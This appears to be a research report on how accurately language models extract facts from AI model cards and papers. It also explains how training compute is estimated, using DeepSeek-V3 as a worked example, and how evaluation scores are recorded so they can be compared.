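Singh and colleagues wrote 20 questions about each of 25 language models, covering things like training data, hardware and biases. Annotators answered them from the original papers and an expert reviewed the answers, which produced 500 question-answer pairs. Of the four models tested, only ChatGPT-3.5 gave any fully correct answers. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but one example still shows a risk of automatic scoring. LLaMA 7B generated the claim that the translation model mBART had set a record on a test called WMT-14, which the mBART paper doesn't mention. A standard measure of text similarity still scored this answer 0.795 out of 1, because its wording was close to that of the correct answer.

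**Rearranging a card.** MCTidy should in principle change only the order of a model card's contents. Toma and colleagues tested it on long English cards for models among the 1,000 most popular on Hugging Face. They broke each card into a checklist of single facts, with a median of 69 per card, and one of the researchers looked for every fact in the rearranged version. Six cards kept all their facts, and the worst kept fewer than half intact. Some losses were harmless, such as a request to cite the model, but others were practical instructions that users would need.

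Only 28 of 1,440 sections (1.9%) contained misplaced material, but this figure makes the results look somewhat better than they were. Three language models screened the sections and people reviewed only those that a majority flagged, so the count excludes anything the screening missed. The template also had a catch-all section, "Additional Information", where nothing could count as misplaced. It took up a median of 9.8% of the card, and images often ended up there.

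Invented or misread material was more common, affecting 147 sections (10.2%). Toma and colleagues consider the risk minimal because the additions were mostly vague and clustered in descriptive sections. The list of intended users and the section on ethical considerations each had problems in 15 of the 48 cards, and in ten cards MCTidy had copied the template's instructions into the ethics section. This is less reassuring for an audit, because in the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat the tool added broad claims about safety practices that the original didn't document, and a reviewer working from the tidied card would have credited DeepSeek with them. MCTidy also made errors in plain facts, such as the developer's name (eight cards) and the licence (four cards).

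Three runs of MCTidy on the same cards gave very similar results, with a median similarity in meaning of 0.97 out of 1. However, a changed digit would barely lower this score, and empty fields raise it. The subsection on decision thresholds was nearly identical across runs because it nearly always read "Not available". Zhang and colleagues noticed the same effect in *MetaGAI*, where the fields on which three models agreed most were mainly those with little evidence to disagree about.

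**Writing a card from files.** MCGenie has to cite a source for everything it writes. The judges found one to three faulty sections in each of the 22 cards with errors. Nobody checked their verdicts by hand, and one of the two main judges was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the cards. The judges saw only the files that a card cited, so they couldn't notice contradictions in other files.

About 60% of the errors were mismatches between a statement and the file cited for it, such as a wrong dataset size, and another 23% were inferences with no support in the files. A citation therefore shows where to check a statement but doesn't prove it. Some of the mismatches arose because the developers' own sources disagree. For OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper large-v3, the paper describes audio input with 80 frequency channels, but the configuration file sets 128. For the language model BLOOM,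 one source gives a vocabulary size of 250,880 and another gives 250,680. The record should keep both values with their spans, because keeping only one would hide a discrepancy that an auditor might want to ask about.

The fields a model can fill in also depend on its input. Toma and colleagues removed the existing cards before running MCGenie, which left the licence blank in 25 of the 48 new cards, compared with 14 of the originals. Some of the missing licences had been on the original card and apparently nowhere else in the files.

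**Research papers and ROADMAP.** In the GPT-4o study, one prompt summarised the paper and a second put the summary into the schema. Each paper took 73 seconds and cost about 5 cents, and only 3.0% of fields were wrong outright. But anything the summary leaves out is also missing from the record.

GPT-5 scored 4,528 out of 4,620 points in the result the team presented in May 2026. Experts gave each field 3 points if it was accurate and complete, 2 if it was accurate but incomplete and 1 if any of it was inaccurate, so a record wrong in every field would still get a third of the points. GPT-5 lost 92 points, at one or two per flawed field, so between 46 and 92 of the 1,540 fields were flawed, or 3% to 6%. That is very good, but with 154 fields per paper it still means roughly five to nine flawed fields per record on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 210 points, and a Claude model, identified as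 Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the methods section and Claude 4.1 Opus in the results, lost 182. The team then ran GPT-5 on 311 papers at about 21 cents each and obtained 283 model cards and 282 dataset cards, but experts scored the output for only the first ten papers.

### What makes a field hard

Newer models still get details wrong. For *DarkMatterFM-Registry* (2026), a catalogue of physics models, GPT-5.5 extracted the records and Claude Fable 5.1 graded a sample of 75 against the source papers. Between 81% and 84% of sections were fully correct, and the grader found none invented. The rate is lower than GPT-5's on ROADMAP partly because a single wrong detail disqualified a whole section. For any verdict other than "correct", the grader had to cite the place in the paper that justified it, a rule that would be worth copying for system cards. But the grader checked only sections with content,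 so the results don't include facts that GPT-5.5 missed by leaving a section empty.

Copying a printed fact is usually easier than classifying something. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers on 85% of free-text fields but only 66% of multiple-choice ones. Its perfect score on whether authors stated their model's purpose is weak evidence of accuracy, because the right answer was "yes" for all 536 papers. A schema for safety documents contains many classifications, such as whether a test was first-party or third-party, and each option needs a definition that two people would apply the same way.

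Linking facts correctly is harder still. Timmer and colleagues recorded all 3,568 results in 43 machine-learning papers by hand and asked language models to extract the same results. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the scores with an F1 of 93 out of 100. When it also had to match each score with the right task, datasets, metric and type of experiment, its F1 fell to 49, even with a list of permitted names to choose from. Without the list, the best model, o4-mini, reached only 30. These are all 2025 models, and current ones would surely do better. The weakness still matters for system cards, because their tables contain scores for several variants under several conditions, and attaching a correct score to the wrong variant produces a false statement.

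Repeating the extraction helps to locate doubtful fields. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports a test in which models extracted seven facts from each of 18 biology papers, with five runs per model. The three best models averaged 92.6% accuracy, but even their results were inconsistent enough that a single run could mislead. Comparing several models over several runs was an efficient way to check the results. Repetition works less well for prose. For *OpenRad*, a catalogue of 1,694 radiology models, Vrettos, Papadaki and colleagues (2026) ran the same extraction repeatedly on 225 papers. Titles, authors and links were typically identical each time, whereas descriptions of a model's limitations had a median similarity of only 41%. Reviewers found that the differences were mostly in wording. Disagreement between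 runs is therefore a useful warning sign for dates and numbers, but it would constantly flag descriptions that differ only in wording.

For *OpenRad*, ten people verified every record. Of their corrections, 78.5% were minor, such as typos and incomplete metrics, and the other 21.5% were major, such as missing fields or broken links.

None of these tests used the long system cards that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI publish, and no study up to early December 2026 appears to report field-by-field accuracy on them. Length alone may not reduce accuracy. Suri and colleagues found no correlation between a paper's length and GPT-4o's accuracy, and Toma and colleagues found no significant link between the number of facts in a card and the number lost. But research papers and Hugging Face cards are much shorter than large system cards, and they contain fewer variants, planned tests and hedged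 statements about safeguards.

Anyone extracting data from system cards should therefore label their own gold set, which needn't be huge. If the program got 95% of 200 fields right, with forty fields taken from each of five cards, its true accuracy would probably be within about three percentage points of that. The margin would be wider if the errors came mostly from one badly formatted card.

### Labelling documents for under three dollars

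The pipeline that Mamirov and colleagues built for the *AI Transparency Atlas* avoids much of this difficulty by recording only how fully a developer disclosed something, not what it disclosed. For each model and each subsection of a template, such as jailbreaks under safety evaluation, a program writes search queries and sends them to Perplexity, which returns sourced passages from model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models independently read the passages and label the disclosure "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the pipeline keeps the majority label. The program then adds up the results using fixed weights, with safety evaluation worth 25% of the total and critical risks 20%.

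Running this on 50 models cost less than $3, or under 6 cents per model. The number of labels produced is unclear because Mamirov and colleagues refer throughout to 23 subsections but list 36 in their table. The weights of those 36 add up to 100%, so the table probably shows the scheme they used. In that case, the pipeline produced 5,400 labels at well under a tenth of a cent each.

The three models can each choose a different one of the three labels, and the paper gives no rule for that case. The models see only what Perplexity returned, so the label "absent" doesn't distinguish information that was never disclosed from information the search missed, as a careful search log would. The paper reports no comparison with human labels, so there is no measured error rate, and the method's low price doesn't show that its scores are valid.

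Reviewers can use a "detailed" label to decide which documents deserve a full extraction, but not to judge whether a developer met a commitment, because the label contains no date, threshold or result to compare with the promise. Mamirov and colleagues would prefer developers to publish 20 to 30 essential fields in a machine-readable file alongside the usual PDF. The 947 section names would then be irrelevant for those fields. Reviewers would still have to check the file against the document, as the two vocabulary sizes for BLOOM show.

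## Training compute: reading a stated figure and estimating a missing one

Training compute is an obvious choice for one of those 20 to 30 fields. It is a single number, and the European Union and California attach legal duties to it at thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations, respectively. But most developers don't publish it, so record keepers often have to estimate it from other facts, such as the model's size and the hours its chips ran. The record then contains both developers' stated figures and other people's estimates, which look alike.

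### What the number covers

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good example because the company published an unusual amount about it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, took 2.664 million of these. Teaching the model to handle longer inputs took another 119,000, and post-training, which shapes its behaviour, took 5,000. According to the report, the total excludes earlier research and trial runs.

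Trial runs matter more at some companies than at others. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, said its own model had cost $7–8 million, with about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development. Wan and colleagues infer that the final run took 20% of the budget at IBM and 80% at Writer. These figures measure dollars rather than operations, but they suggest that total compute could be five times the final run's compute at one company and only 1.25 times at another. The transparency index therefore scores the two compute figures as separate indicators.

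A model can also learn from another model's output, which is called distillation. DeepSeek used one of its R1 reasoning models as a teacher for V3. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 excludes the compute that went into R1. They want developers to count everything that goes into the final system, including teachers and data preparation, because a developer could otherwise stay under a legal threshold by moving work into a stage that doesn't count. They would exempt freely available models and data, and work done only to reduce risks to society. A company could describe a good deal of ordinary training as safety work to claim the second exemption, so they recommend an itemised report that justifies each exemption. Such a report would also be much easier to put into a record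 than one total.

The record also has to name the exact model. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model might use very little compute itself, and whether its product counts as large depends on whether the total includes the base model's training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the method behind its model database, includes the base model's compute in the total and lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column.

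Units can also cause errors. FLOP is a number of operations, whereas FLOP/s is a speed, and authors often write "FLOPs" for either. Some software counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while chip makers count two, so a figure can be off by a factor of two even when the arithmetic is correct. Older papers use petaflop-days, each worth about 10^20 FLOP. Developers have also moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and now 8-bit ones, which chips process faster but less precisely. Epoch AI counts every operation equally whatever the format, which keeps the totals simple but treats an 8-bit multiplication as equal to a 32-bit one.

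People can miss even very large unit errors. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems that write research reports, includes a case where a generated statement gave V3's training as "2,788M" GPU-hours. That is a thousand times too many, and would have taken about 155 years on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. A human annotator marked the statement right and a language model marked it wrong. But the model also wrongly described the $5.6 million cost as a community estimate that DeepSeek's report doesn't include, an error the published assessment doesn't mention. The report gives the cost as $5.576 million, calculated from an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The figure is therefore both stated by the developer and an estimate, and a record needs to allow for both labels.

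### Two formulas

The first way to estimate training compute is to count operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers in the model. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total is therefore about six operations per parameter per token. If the developer trained on the same data more than once, the token count should include every pass.

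This holds for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small sub-networks. It has 671 billion parameters, but about 37 billion are active for any one token, and only those belong in the formula.

The second formula starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

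Peak speed is the manufacturer's stated maximum for the chip. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the training run achieves, and it is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large training runs at 30–50%. Peak speed depends on the number format, and data sheets also list a higher figure that assumes sparsity (skipping zeros). According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, sparsity is relevant only when running a finished model, not when training one.

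For V3, the first formula gives 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP. The second should use only the 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining, or 9.59 billion chip-seconds, because the 14.8 trillion tokens belong to that stage alone. V3's chips, Nvidia H800s, have a peak of about 988 trillion operations a second in BF16, a common 16-bit format. At full utilisation, they would have performed 9.48 × 10^24 operations in that time.

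Dividing the first result by this maximum gives an implied utilisation of 35%, which is within the normal range. The same check catches the most tempting mistake, using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation.

| Estimate for V3's pretraining | FLOP | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, 37 billion active parameters | 3.29 × 10^24 | 35% (implied) |
| Operations, 671 billion total parameters | 5.96 × 10^25 | 629% (implied) |
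| Hardware, low end of the usual range | 2.84 × 10^24 | 30% (assumed) |
| Hardware, high end of the usual range | 4.74 × 10^24 | 50% (assumed) |
| Hardware, DeepSeek's own measurement | 3.69 × 10^24 | 39% (measured) |

The estimate based on total parameters is 18 times too high, and the chips would have had to run at more than six times their maximum speed to reach it. The number itself doesn't look wrong. A program that extracted "671B parameters" and "14.8T tokens" would have copied both correctly, with genuine evidence spans, and still placed V3's training compute at six times the European threshold instead of about a third of it.

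The measured utilisation comes from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from the company about its hardware. It implies about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion from the formula. Most of the gap is probably attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another. These comparisons add operations without adding parameters, so the shortcut of six operations per parameter misses them. The paper gives two utilisation figures, 38.94% and 43.73%, depending on whether one counts half of the possible comparisons or all of them. The model needs only half, because it compares each token only with earlier ones. The higher figure raises the estimate by 12%, to 4.14 × 10^24, so the total can vary with the choice of definition even when a developer has measured its own speed.

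Confusing number formats could cause a larger error. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in an 8-bit format, in which these chips have about twice the peak speed they have in 16-bit, but it calculated utilisation against the 16-bit peak. Multiplying the 8-bit peak by the published 39% would give about double the right answer, so a utilisation figure is only usable together with the peak it refers to.

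The later paper allows another check because it gives a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the figure in the technical report. The agreement makes a typing error very unlikely. It is weaker evidence against deliberate misreporting, since both papers come from DeepSeek. If the company had reported only half its hours, the implied utilisation would have been 69%, high enough to raise questions, but an understatement of 10% or 20% would go unnoticed.

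### What developers disclose

Few developers publish enough to work out how much compute they used for training. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on nine compute indicators, including compute for the final run, hardware, training time, energy and water. The average score was 26%. IBM and Writer each scored 100%, and the average without them was 12%.

| Company | Share of compute indicators satisfied |
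|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 44% |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 22% |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 11% |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0% |

The 11% in the table is a single point and means little. Nine companies named their compute provider and only nine scored any points, so the one point that Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI each received must be for naming the provider. Amazon and Google presumably named themselves.

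Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute the final training run used. Outsiders could try to calculate it for the other companies, but the first formula needs the amount of training data, which only five of the 13 companies disclosed (Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer). According to Wan and colleagues, the developers of the models that probably used the most compute, based on Epoch AI's estimates, disclose the least about it. These gaps matter most because those models are nearest to the legal thresholds or furthest above them.

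OpenAI got a zero because it chose not to answer, since it filled in its own report and saw the compute questions. Anthropic's zero depends on the researchers' search, but it is very likely right, since a company that published its training compute would probably do so somewhere prominent.

AI21 Labs reported 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP for Jurassic-2 in 2024 but gave no equivalent figure for Jamba-1.6 a year later. A failed search can't explain the missing figure, because AI21 Labs wrote its own report in both years and was asked for exactly this number in 2025. An outsider can't easily estimate it with the first formula, because the company also got no credit for disclosing the size of its training data. AI21 Labs may have disclosed the earlier figure partly because of the index. Bommasani and colleagues found that the company gained 50 points in the six months between the first two editions, and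 that several companies gave figures for FLOP and hardware for the first time in the reports they wrote for the second.

These scores describe the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, so they can't be used for models released in 2026. A newer model's field should stay blank until someone has read that model's own documents.

### How Epoch AI fills the gaps

Epoch AI maintains the largest public database of such figures. According to Epoch AI's *AI Models*, it covers more than 3,500 models, going back to 1950. An automated web search looks for new releases every week, and staff add others by hand.

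Where a developer has published its training compute, Epoch AI records that figure. Otherwise it prefers to count operations, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. Its example of the hardware method is OpenAI's ImageGPT. OpenAI had written that the largest version took roughly 2,500 days on a V100 chip, but did not specify the number format. Epoch AI assumed two of the four inputs. It chose 16-bit numbers, reasoning that a large company in 2020 would have used them, and a utilisation of 30%. Both assumptions are reasonable, and they give an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

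When a developer publishes neither its data nor its hardware, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute across models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute the developer's model would have needed for its score. It repeats the fit with some results held out to see whether the estimate is stable. The method assumes that the developer was about as efficient as its rivals, so it would give a figure well above the true one for a company that trained more efficiently. Epoch AI limits the comparison to models of similar efficiency where it can, and warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how compute affects scores, because that would be circular.

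Every record also has a confidence grade. "Confident" means the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the one given, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. Since June 2024 these have been 90% intervals, so roughly one value in ten should fall outside its range. GPT-4's compute is graded "Speculative" because the estimate depends on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time.

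This grade doesn't separate stated figures from estimates. Epoch AI gives "Confident" both to a figure printed in a developer's paper and to an estimate for which it had to assume only the utilisation. The grade also covers compute, parameters and data size together and reflects whichever is least certain, so a model with a published compute figure and a guessed amount of data would get a poor grade for both. The information a compliance check needs is in a different column, "Training compute estimation method", which is listed among the fields in DataHub's *All AI Models*, a copy of the dataset.

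Epoch AI uses language models for extraction, but its documentation mentions them for only one field, the number format. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) describes the procedure. A script searches technical reports and code for terms such as "fp16" and keeps 3,000 characters on either side of each match. GPT-4.1 reads these extracts and returns findings with supporting evidence. A second model call weighs the findings from all sources, giving technical reports priority over code, which may have changed since, and then chooses a label or reports that there is no information.

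The script found a format for 272 of 837 notable models. Against 194 rows that people had labelled by hand, it was wrong in eight, or 4%. Most of these errors were in cases where the format had to be inferred from context, such as the hardware of the period. Sometimes it gave a firm answer on weak evidence, and sometimes it didn't flag uncertainty when sources conflicted. The error rate is good for a supporting field, but the format affects the peak speed used to estimate compute, so a wrong format can put the estimate off by a factor of two or more.

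### Keeping stated and estimated values apart

An estimate that is accurate enough for a chart of industry trends may be too imprecise to determine whether a company has a legal duty. Suppose a model's training compute is estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold, and the estimate is graded "Confident". The interval runs from about 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, so the model may well be below the threshold. A "Confident" estimate has to exceed 3 × 10^25 before the whole interval is above the threshold, and a "Speculative" one has to exceed about 3 × 10^26.

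Many cases are uncertain. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23, the EU's lower threshold, for general-purpose models, and another 126 that were possibly above it. The database has a separate yes-or-no field for "possibly over", which is a sensible way to record those models without inventing a number for them.

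European rules require much more precision from the developers themselves. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either formula. A summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), says developers must document their method and come within 30% of the true value. They can do this because they know their own utilisation. For V3, the operation count is 11% below the figure from DeepSeek's measured speed, or 21% below it when counting the whole attention table. Outsiders can seldom get so close, and even when they do, their totals may cover different things. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the total must include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, about which developers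 publish even less than about pretraining.

V3 is an easy case because the stages missing from the estimate would have to add up to twice the main run to bring the total to 10^25. For a model at 8 × 10^24, they would need to add only a quarter, so whether the total reaches 10^25 could depend on how much synthetic data the company had generated.

A record should have one field for what the developer stated, with its evidence span, and another for the estimate, with its method, inputs, stages covered, range and the name of whoever made it. For V3, the stated FLOP field is empty, the stated GPU-hours are 2.788 million, and the estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining only. If stated and estimated figures share a column, a reader could mistake an outsider's estimate for the company's own statement and accuse the company of ignoring a duty it may not have. The estimate should stay in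 the record even after the developer states a figure. A developer might state a figure slightly below a threshold while its published hardware and training time imply one well above it, and overwriting the estimate would delete the evidence of the discrepancy.

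## Evaluation results: making reported scores comparable

Training compute figures that cover the same stages can be compared directly, but test scores often can't, because a score depends on how the test was run as well as on the model. In 2023, Meta's language model LLaMA 65B had two reported scores, 63.7% and 48.8%, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) attributes the gap to the software that ran the test. Such programs can differ, for example, in whether they check only the letter the model picks or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each answer.

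Guessing would score about 25%, so LLaMA scored either 39 or 24 points above chance. A rival with 55% would look worse than LLaMA when compared with the higher score and better when compared with the lower one. If a record includes only the model's name, the benchmark's name and a score, readers can't tell which comparison is fair.

LLaMA 65B is obsolete, but newer tests can differ in more ways. Many run the model as an agent inside a scaffold (software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step). Batzner and colleagues compared two scaffolds, Claude Code and CORE-Agent, on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. Claude Code cost less than CORE-Agent with both Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but it was more accurate with one model and less accurate with the other. The gap in accuracy between the two models therefore depends on the scaffold.

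### One record, five blocks

*Every Eval Ever* is a format for recording test results and a public database of them, which held more than 200,000 results by May 2026. Each record describes one run of one model and has five blocks of fields.

The source block has one field for how the contributor got the result (by copying it from a document or leaderboard, or by running the test) and another for who ran the test (the developer, an independent party or the contributor). Separate fields help with system cards, where developers often report tests run by outside firms. If the firm has published its own report, the record should cite that too. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks, publishes corrections and, where disclosure is appropriate, releases its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

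In the model block, a contributor enters the developer and model name in a standard format. The contributor also records how the tester accessed the model, because the same weights can give different results on different hosting services or with different versions of the software that runs them.

The settings block covers choices such as temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is, and maximum answer length. If a setting is unknown, the contributor leaves it out instead of filling in a usual default, and the record marks it as absent.

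The results block contains each score, whether higher or lower is better, the possible range, and any measure of uncertainty. A score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxicity but poor on most tests of coding. Even a named metric can be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues got a perplexity of 5.47 for Llama-2-7B with one program and 8.79 with another, from the same total error on the same text, because the first program divided the error by the number of tokens and the second by the number of words.

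The last block is an optional file that lists the prompt, the model's output and the score for each question. Few publishers of results provide one, but it can explain differences that an average hides. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen tests and compared their answers one by one with the official records. On one reasoning test, the official answers for a model called Pythia were all blank and scored zero, whereas the rerun produced real answers, some of them right. On another test, the two runs used different questions because the order of the data had changed, so the same recipe selected different ones.

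Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 can serve as an example of how to fill in a record. Its score on BrowseComp, the web research test that Anthropic later rescored, would look like this:

| Block | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | how obtained | copied from a document (system card, corrected version) |
| Source | who ran the test | the developer |
| Model | developer and name | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
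| Settings | set-up | single agent |
| Settings | temperature, answer length, plan and limits of the run | as printed in the card, otherwise omitted |
| Results | benchmark | BrowseComp |
| Results | metric | share of questions answered correctly, from 0 to 1, higher is better |
| Results | score | 0.7401 |

The "single agent" entry matters because a team of agents might score differently on the same questions. The score is consistent with BrowseComp's question count, since 937 correct answers out of 1,266 is 74.01%. Adding back the nine answers that Anthropic marked wrong gives 946, or 74.72%, which is the score it first published. *Every Eval Ever* doesn't allow edits to accepted records. Contributors add corrections separately, so the database would keep the old score and the reason for the change.

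Most records contain much less information than the format allows. The database draws on 31 formats, and Batzner and colleagues gave each format equal weight when calculating averages. On this measure, every record names the model and 96% link to a source for the benchmark, but only 27% name the service that ran the model and 23% give the temperature. If each result is weighted equally instead, the service is unknown or missing for over 98% of results.

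### Five levels and four signals

The *Every Eval Ever* database keeps names largely as contributors entered them. Its list of the 25 most tested models has 610 runs for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and another 604 for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", and Gemini 2.5 Pro also appears twice. Anyone counting how many groups had tested a model would get the wrong answer. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a layer on top of the database that merges such names, adds descriptions of the benchmarks and places each score in a hierarchy of five levels. Their example is a score of 0.994 for OpenAI's GPT-5 on "MATH":

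| Level | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | a group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | a collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | one test with its own questions and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | a part of the benchmark | advanced-math |
| Metric | the scoring rule | accuracy |

The composite level prevents double counting. One record for GPT-4o from HELM, a test suite run at Stanford, contains five benchmark scores and their mean, 0.634. Reuel and colleagues separate the six numbers and label the mean as a summary, so that it doesn't enter any average as a sixth benchmark. They also keep HELM's name for its metric on MMLU-Pro, "COT correct", which means the model reasoned in writing before answering. Renaming it "accuracy" would have made the scores look interchangeable with those from runs without written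 reasoning.

Mistakes about levels are easy to make, and another of their worked examples contains a small one. The company Writer tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and got 0.8434, or 167 correct answers. But the system attaches a description of the full GPQA, which has 448 questions. A reader who used 448 to calculate the margin of error would make the score look more precise than it is.

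*Evaluation Cards* then calculates four signals from the records.

Reproducibility is a yes-or-no check on whether the record has the settings someone would need to rerun the test. For ordinary tests, these are only temperature and maximum answer length. For tests of agents, the record must also include the test software, the plan and the limits of the run. If any of these is missing, the result gets a flag. The check is lenient because it ignores the hardware and the random seed, which can also change a score.

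Completeness is about the benchmark's documentation and is an average over 28 fields. Most count as 0 or 1, and a field with four parts of which two are filled counts as 0.5. Provenance covers who reported the score and whether anyone else did. Comparability applies when there are at least two scores for the same model, benchmark and metric, and raises a flag if

(highest score − lowest score) ÷ range of the metric > 0.05

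For LLaMA 65B on MMLU, this gives (63.7 − 48.8) ÷ 100 = 0.149, which is nearly three times the threshold. The correction to Sonnet 4.6's BrowseComp score gives 0.007 and would not be flagged. The threshold is the same for every benchmark, so random variation between runs will trigger more flags on short tests. It takes a difference of ten answers to cross the threshold on GPQA Diamond and 64 on BrowseComp.

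The system gives no grades. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind it, treats each absent field as "a claim not made" rather than an error. This rule is sensible for a compliance record too, because it separates recording that a setting is missing from judging the developer. Reuel and colleagues also warn that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of good testing. The score measures only documentation, so a bad test could still score high if it were fully documented.

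### The June 2026 audit

Reuel and colleagues applied the four signals to all 101,955 results in their collection on 4 June 2026. The results came from 30 organisations and covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. After merging names, they had 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. Maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and temperature from 93.9%. The plan and limits were missing from every agent test. The median completeness of the benchmark documentation was 10.7%.

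The audit also compares developers with third parties on 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both had reported results. On average, third parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic rerun settings, and developers 0.0%.

That zero describes the database, not necessarily the developers' documents. Much of the data comes from converters that read the log files of testing software, where settings are usually in a fixed place, and from leaderboards, which tend to show only scores. If a developer gave the temperature in a footnote of a system card and a contributor copied only the table of scores, the audit would count the setting as missing. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to read the cards behind the 180 pairs. The EvalEval Coalition invites developers to add missing settings and flag wrong scores, so the figure could improve without any change in what developers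 publish.

Independent checks are rare. Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. Only 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks came solely from the developer, compared with 15.1% on agent benchmarks.

Where several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric, they often disagreed. There were 181 such groups, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5% of the range. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, the reported scores run from 84.7% to 98.9%. (Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower rate of disagreement, 7.2%, but its denominator is all pairs with more than one reporter, presumably including many without scores on a shared metric.)

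Some of the disagreements may come from comparing different models that share a name. The most striking disagreement in the audit is over Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, where Hugging Face reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two testers may have tested different models.

Reuel and colleagues checked their name matching by hand on random samples of 200 names of each kind. It was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If the errors are independent, all three names would be matched correctly for about 66% of results (0.983 × 0.867 × 0.774). The real share is probably higher, because the samples gave an obscure benchmark the same weight as a popular one with thousands of results. But the team refined its matching rules on this same data, so accuracy on new names would probably be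 lower.

If the program treats two benchmarks as one, it creates disagreements that don't exist, and the 51.9% is too high. If it treats one benchmark as two, it misses a second reporter, and the 98.2% is too high. These errors affect the 96.5% much less, because whether a temperature is reported doesn't depend on the benchmark's name.

The collection isn't a random sample either. It contains only language model results that people contributed or programs could scrape, and it overrepresents English-language benchmarks and leading models. Reuel and colleagues expect the missing results to differ systematically from the collected ones, but can't estimate by how much. The percentages therefore describe this collection well, but public reporting in general only roughly.

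### Tests of dangerous capabilities

A good record of an ordinary benchmark result needs perhaps a dozen settings. A record of dangerous-capability tests needs more, because developers use these tests to support a judgement about risk, which they state in prose. For example, no single score expresses Anthropic's conclusion about how far Claude Fable 5.1 could help someone make a weapon. A useful record has to include the conclusion, the tests behind it and the developer's reasoning from the tests to the conclusion.

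*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a report should contain for a reader to assess tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies.

| Group | Criteria | What the report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | the danger the test relates to, the scores that would matter, an example question |
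| Construction and grading | 9 | number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers and how |
| Elicitation | 3 | model version, active safeguards, methods used to get the model's best performance |
| Performance | 3 | average or maximum scores, uncertainty, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | how people did on the test, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | the conclusion, what would have overturned it, predictions, time for review, disagreements |

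Some criteria are alternatives. A test has either human or automatic grading, and either a human baseline or a reason for not having one, so at most 23 normally apply to one test.

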